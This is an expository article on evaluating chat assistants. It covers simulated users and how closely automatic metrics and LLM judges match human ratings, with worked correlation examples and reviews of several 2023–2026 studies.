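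A simulator's size seems to matter less than its training data. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports good results from fine-tuned models with a billion parameters or fewer, while conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low for realism.

### What simulated users are good for

The most obvious advantage of simulated users is their low cost. In SimulatorArena, a conversation with a simulated user cost about ten cents, while one with a paid participant cost at least $5.33. At that rate, running Laban and colleagues' sharding experiments with people would have cost over a million dollars.

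Simulated users also give experimenters more control than human participants do. The same simulated student can take the same problem to 18 tutors without learning anything from the earlier sessions. An experimenter can change one thing, such as whether a fact comes in the first message or the fifth, and keep everything else nearly the same. This can show that the timing of information affects a model, even if real users rarely reveal facts at that pace.

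Using simulated users to compare two assistants is safer than using them to estimate how well either would do with the public, because a fault such as excessive politeness can affect both assistants equally. The comparison is misleading if the simulator's faults help one assistant more than the other. For example, a simulator that reveals everything at once can hide a difference in how well the assistants ask questions. Suppose one dinner-planning assistant always asks about allergies and another never does. If a simulated host mentions a guest's nut allergy in the first message, both can suggest safe desserts and score the same. If a real host forgets to mention it, only the first assistant finds out in time.

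It helps to test separately whether a simulator behaves like real users and whether it ranks systems as real users do, as *AutoSim* (2026) does for conversational search. Naous and colleagues recommend simulation for finding faults that affect many users, and real participants for learning about experts or particular groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for the broad comparison, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, that cover every domain. They also suggest reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

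## How closely automatic scores match human ratings

A developer can trust an automatic score only after checking it against human ratings. Researchers have people score some conversations, run the metric on the same ones, and compute a correlation or a kappa between the two sets of scores. Published results range from about zero to 0.9. Some automatic judges are better than others, but a single metric can get results at both ends of that range on the same data.

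### One metric, two correlations

In this invented example, people rate three conversations with each of three chat systems on a ten-point scale, and a metric scores the same nine conversations.

| System | Human scores | Human average | Metric's scores | Metric's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 |

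The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1, and a developer who only wants to know which system is best could use this metric. Within each system, however, the metric ranks conversations in the opposite order from people. For example, the conversation with A that people liked least gets the metric's highest score for A.

The instance-level correlation covers all nine conversations. Pearson's formula multiplies the human score's distance from the human mean by the metric score's distance from the metric's mean for each conversation (both means are 4), then adds up the products. The nine products are 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0. Differences between systems add 6 to that sum, and differences within systems subtract 6.

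Now suppose the systems are further apart, so that people give A 2, 3 and 4, B 5, 6 and 7, and C 8, 9 and 10. The metric again gives each system the right average but ranks its conversations in reverse order. The instance-level correlation is now 0.8, although the metric is no better at comparing two conversations with the same system. A high correlation over conversations pooled from several systems may show only that the metric can tell good systems from bad ones.

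Real metrics are rarely this bad, and their random errors largely cancel in an average, as individual raters' errors do. Averaging doesn't remove an error that favours the same system every time, and some judges' preference for long or heavily formatted replies can cause such an error.

An instance-level correlation is easier to interpret as a probability. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped and correlate at r, the metric puts two randomly chosen conversations in the same order as people do with probability

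1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

That is 56% for a correlation of 0.2, 63% for 0.4, 70% for 0.6 and 86% for 0.9. Tossing a coin gives 50%.

### Conversations by professional writers

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, is a large recent test of automatic metrics. The researchers work for Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and hired professional script writers through it to create the dataset, UPHELD. It has 800 conversations, averaging about 11 turns, about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone, cancelling a subscription or solving a maths problem.

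At each point in a conversation, the researchers hid the writer's next message and had language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3, write a replacement. As controls, the researchers added a paraphrase of the hidden message and a random message. Five people compared each new message with the writer's without knowing where either came from. They rated the similarity of the content (from 1 to 5) and of the style (1, 3 or 5), and marked whether the new message was a reasonable way to continue.

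The five raters' average kappa was only 0.33, and they all gave the same label to about a quarter of the items. The table shows how closely automatic scores matched their ratings.

| Metric | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of message embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| LLM judge, four different prompts | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
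| Random forest combining all the metrics | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The embedding metric turns each message into one vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It matched human ratings of content better than every LLM judge did. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, learned from the human ratings how to combine the other scores. Subasic and colleagues report that it improved on the best single metric by 30% to 40%, but the figures in the table show a gain of about 9% for content and 49% for style.

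The random forest also transferred poorly. Its correlation for content fell to 0.23 on replies from Chatbot Arena and to 0.32 on Topical-Chat, a collection of human conversations about set topics. A linear regression on the same metrics scored 0.59 on UPHELD, 0.50 on Chatbot Arena and 0.58 on Topical-Chat. The forest had apparently learned patterns specific to UPHELD.

These results are weaker evidence against LLM judges than they seem, because two of the three ratings measure how closely a reply resembles one particular human reply, not how good it is. In one example, a student asks how much money Janet has if she starts with five dollars, spends three and gets a dollar fifty back. The writer's reply gives the answer and offers to explain it, while the model's reply works through the sum and reaches the same answer. A rater gave the model's reply 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest mark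 for style, but accepted it as a reasonable continuation. Raters also scored GPT-3.5 above the newer GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o was wordier than the writers.

Labels like these could favour metrics that compare a reply with a reference. The judges also received the reference, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but the raters and the judges had different instructions. The prompt with the lowest score for content, 0.23, asked whether the message seemed "natural and human generated", not whether it had the same content. None of the four prompts asked about style, so in the style column the judges and raters were answering different questions. Raters were also told to give a reply with extra detail at most 3 for content, but the judges' prompts left out this rule.

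However, better prompts might not have helped much. When Subasic and colleagues gave the judge the raters' own instructions, its correlation for content fell from 0.40 to 0.36. They don't name the model they used as judge, so the result may reflect that model more than LLM judges in general.

Reasonableness is the only rating that doesn't depend on the reference, and the embedding metric has no advantage in predicting it. No single metric did better than 0.17. Raters found the replies of every model except the random control reasonable well over 80% of the time, which left little variation for any metric to match. UPHELD is therefore good evidence that software is mediocre at reproducing people's similarity ratings, but it says little about whether automatic judges can tell a good reply from a bad one.

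The judges matched people much better where people agreed. In a separate breakdown, the yes-or-no judge's correlation for content was 0.33 across all items, 0.59 where more than half of the raters chose the same label, and 0.83 where all five did. ROUGE-L's correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.68. Part of the rise is probably because clear cases are easier to score. But the raters agreed most on the paraphrases and the random messages, which lie at the two ends of the scale, and a wider spread of scores raises a correlation, as it did for systems A, B and C.

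### Studies with higher agreement

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) is a spoken version of Scale AI's MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model uses what the user said earlier. It contains 452 conversations recorded with 47 speakers. For each conversation, a person wrote a few yes-or-no criteria for the final reply, such as whether it avoids mentioning leather products. Six LLM judges marked the 1,712 criteria from the text of the replies, and human graders marked the same criteria. Agreement between the judges and the human graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

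As in the text version, the criteria explain much of this success, because they spare the judge from having to remember the conversation. Agreement on whole replies could be lower, since a reply has about four criteria and must meet all of them. The judge matched people on 93% of criteria, so if its errors were independent, all four labels would match for only about 75% of replies. (The final verdicts would match more often, because one failed criterion is enough to fail a reply.)

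*MultiTalk* (2026) reports correlations just as high for a much vaguer task. It tests speech models on recordings of real group conversations, mostly meetings, that average 33 minutes. The model plays one of the participants. A judge reads the transcript with the model's lines inserted and grades qualities such as keeping track of who said what and handling disagreement. People graded 20 samples from each of five models. Spearman's correlation between their final scores and the judge's was 0.90 for Gemma 4 and 0.85 for Qwen3.5. Correlations for the three groups of qualities behind the final score ranged from 0.73 to 0.89.

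These correlations pool samples from all five models, so they could come partly from differences between models, as in the invented example. The models' average final scores were between 2.5 and 13.2 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for the real participants. In the Chinese conversations, two models scored below 1 and the best two about 16. A judge and a person can easily agree that a model contributed almost nothing. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the judge can recognise failure, but they don't show that it could rank two competent participants.

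Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, describe the agreement between people and LLM judges as very high. They evaluated LAPDOG, a chatbot that plays a character and looks up short stories to add to the character's background. For each of 20 dialogues, two people and two LLM judges (o1 and DeepSeek-R1) rated three replies from 1 to 5. One reply came from LAPDOG, one from the same kind of chatbot without the stories, and one from the person in the original conversation.

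The instance-level correlations are moderate. Averaged over the three sources of replies, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 for the four pairings of a person with a judge. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.44, so the judges matched a person about as well as another person did. The judges also did much better than BLEU, ROUGE-L and another word-overlap score, whose correlations with the human ratings ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. But a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to ranking two replies in the same order about 65% of the time.

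The judges' average scores for the three systems correlate at 0.99 with the human averages, though agreement on single replies was only moderate. People gave the original replies 3.85, the plain chatbot 2.83 and LAPDOG 2.45, and the judges gave them 4.08, 2.60 and 2.40. But with only three systems, a random ranking would match the human order one time in six. The difference between LAPDOG and the plain chatbot also wasn't statistically significant.

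The study is small, so a correlation of 0.44 over 20 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.74. One of the two human raters was Traum.

### Scoring whole conversations

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison across qualities, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 30 language models as judges on 12 collections of dialogues. Raters scored single replies in six collections and whole conversations in the rest.

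Many of the human ratings the study needed didn't exist, so it used GPT-4 to supply the missing ones. Of the six collections of whole conversations, only one, with 125 dialogues, had human ratings for the five qualities in the study. The GPT-4 ratings seem to have inflated the automatic judges' correlations. For the specificity of replies, ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the full set of labels and 0.41 with the human ratings alone. For Google's PaLM 2, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.32.

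Against human labels only, GPT-4 was the best judge on average, with these correlations:

| Single replies | Correlation | Whole conversations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.70 | Coherence | 0.76 |
| Overall quality | 0.68 | Overall quality | 0.74 |
| Understandability | 0.56 | Engagingness | 0.69 |
| Interestingness | 0.54 | Informativeness | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | Diversity | 0.53 |

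Zhang and colleagues also deliberately damaged dialogues and counted how often a judge's score fell by more than a set amount. When they added a self-contradiction, ChatGPT's score fell that much in 7.5% of cases, while the score from Tulu 13B, an open model whose ratings had correlated less well with the reference labels, did so in 64.5%. When they shuffled the order of the messages, the figures were 53.5% for ChatGPT and 13.5% for Tulu. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT gave ratings and Tulu's score was a probability. Still, despite its higher correlation with the reference labels, ChatGPT was much worse at noticing self-contradiction, which matters in long conversations.

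A newer test of conversation-level scoring had much worse results. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at DSTC12, the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge. Six students held 120 conversations of roughly 15 turns each with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Topics included finding an apartment and getting help with late homework. Afterwards the students rated the chatbot on ten qualities, and competitors tried to predict these ratings with open models of fewer than 13 billion parameters.

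Only two teams entered, and neither beat the organisers' baseline, a simple prompt for Llama 3 8B. The table shows Spearman correlations for seven of the qualities.

| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Curiosity about the user | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
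| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Average of all ten, ignoring minus signs | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average of all ten, with minus signs | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The organisers ranked the teams by average absolute correlation, because a team might have scored a quality in the wrong direction by mistake. This also rewards a metric whose scores consistently run opposite to the human ratings, and the two teams swap places when the signs are restored. With 120 conversations, a correlation must be at least about 0.18 in absolute value to be statistically significant by the usual test. Only 10 of the 30 correlations are that large, and one of those is negative.

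All the metrics preferred Mistral's chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this is probably why the correlations were so much lower than on the development data. Scoring more conversations wouldn't correct this error, because the metrics would keep overrating the same system. The size limit also matters, since GPT-4 did far better on whole conversations in the 2023 study. But that study used older chatbots, whose faults were often obvious, and a stronger judge might also have struggled with the students' conversations.

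### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What the judges scored | Items compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonça and colleagues | Ten broad qualities of a conversation | 120 conversations | 0.17 on average, ignoring minus signs |
| Subasic and colleagues | Likeness to a writer's message (content) | Single replies | 0.23 to 0.40 |
| Zhang and Traum | Overall quality of a reply | 20 replies per source | 0.29 to 0.54 |
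| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 only | Five qualities of a conversation | 125 conversations | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| *MultiTalk* | Behaviour in a group conversation | 100 samples from five models | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Gosai and colleagues | One written criterion at a time | 1,712 criteria | kappa of 0.77 to 0.87 |

For yes-or-no labels, kappa equals Pearson's correlation when both sides say yes equally often, so the last row is roughly comparable with the others.

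Even studies that report a single number compare scores at different levels. For example, Dou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between GPT-4o's ratings of tutoring sessions and the participants' own, but this is over group averages, so it belongs with the system-level figures.

Precise questions help both the judge and the human raters. "Does the reply avoid leather products?" has one answer, while a student rating a chatbot's "talent" has to decide what the word means. The DSTC12 baseline prompt defined talent and skill in the same words, as competence with accurate and relevant information, but the scores correlated at 0.10 with the students' ratings of talent and at −0.10 with their ratings of skill.

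Automatic scores correlate with human ratings more easily when conversations differ clearly in quality. Any sensible metric can separate a few terrible conversations from the rest, but when all the replies are fluent and broadly helpful, the differences are subtle and people disagree about them. The source of the dialogues has a similar effect. MultiChallenge's conversations come from people who were trying to make a model fail in a way that others could verify, so each contains a fault that is easy to state. The students in the DSTC12 conversations had no such instruction, and the student who asked for help is the best judge of how much the chatbot seemed to care.

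### Human disagreement as a ceiling

No metric can match raters perfectly if they don't match one another. In a simple model, each rating is the true quality of the conversation plus the rater's own random error, and all raters make errors of the same size. If any two raters then correlate at r, a metric that measured the true quality perfectly would correlate with the average of k raters at

√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

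A perfect metric's correlation with a single rater would be √r, where r is the correlation between two raters. Zhang and Traum's two raters correlated at 0.44, so a perfect metric would reach only about 0.66 with one of them, and a judge with errors as large as a person's would reach 0.44. Their automatic judges averaged 0.43, so by this measure they did about as well as a third human rater would have.

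Averaging scores from more raters raises the highest correlation a metric can reach. If two raters correlate at 0.33, a perfect metric would reach 0.57 against one rater and 0.84 against the average of five. This is only a rough guide to UPHELD, because its 0.33 is a kappa, not a correlation. Still, the embedding metric's 0.58 could be close to the limit or well short of it, depending on whether it was compared with single ratings or averages.

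The formula can also be used to check high correlations. A metric can correlate at 0.90 with one rater only if raters would correlate with one another at 0.81 or more. That is possible for MultiTalk, because the final score averages 14 or 15 grades and some of the raters' errors cancel. But MultiTalk doesn't report agreement between its human raters, so readers can't tell how close the judge came to the ceiling.

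The model treats disagreement as random error, which isn't always right. Two students may want different things from a chatbot and both rate it accurately. Averaging their scores then produces a stable number, but a metric that matches it closely could be a poor guide to what either student wants.

### Which qualities judges match best

Automatic judges agree most closely with human ratings when they check a specific written criterion. Among broader qualities, they do best on coherence, relevance and overall quality. In the DSTC12 results, correlations with human ratings were low but most consistent for overall quality, and the best correlations for curiosity and repetition were about as high. Curiosity and repetition are also easy to see in a transcript, because a reader can count a chatbot's questions and notice when it repeats itself.

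Automatic scores match human ratings worst on skill, empathy and the other impressions that a person forms by taking part in the conversation. They also do poorly on the specificity of a reply, even though it is visible in the text. GPT-4 seems to judge specificity by different criteria than people do. Zhang and colleagues ranked 32 models as judges of single replies, once by their agreement with GPT-4's labels and once by their agreement with people's. The two rankings correlated at only 0.55 for specificity, compared with 0.87 or more for the other four qualities. People also disagree with each other about specificity, as Google's raters did for Meena.

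UPHELD provides the best evidence on style, but that evidence is poor because the judges' prompts never mentioned style. No result here covers satisfaction, meaning whether the conversation met the user's need. τ-bench's results are only weakly related to customers' own verdicts, but its score comes from a database check, not a judge, so this doesn't show how well judges measure satisfaction.

### Reading a reported correlation

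Agreement figures are often based on fewer items than they appear to be. ImpactBench's figure, for example, seems to be based on 36 conversations. A system-level correlation over five or six chatbots has only five or six data points, however many conversations were scored for each, so one misjudged chatbot can change it substantially.

The comparison also depends on who supplied the "human" scores and how the researchers pooled them. Labels from GPT-4 made other models look like better judges than they were. If a study pools several systems, only the correlation within each system shows whether the metric can compare two conversations with the same assistant. Researchers can compute this correlation from the same data as the pooled one, but few publish it.

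Which measure of agreement with human ratings matters most depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two versions of a dinner-planning assistant needs a metric that ranks systems as people do, but can tolerate random errors on single conversations. To find the conversations in which the assistant suggested nuts to someone with an allergy, the developer needs a judge that detects that fault, which even a very high instance-level correlation doesn't guarantee.

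Suppose people score 1,000 conversations about dinner out of 10. For 990 of them the scores average 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the other ten, in which the assistant suggested nuts, all get 1. If a judge copies the human scores on the 990 and gives each of the ten dangerous conversations a 7, its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the human scores, even though it missed every dangerous reply. The developer would learn more by testing the judge on 50 conversations that contain the fault and 50 that don't, and counting how many it gets right in each group.
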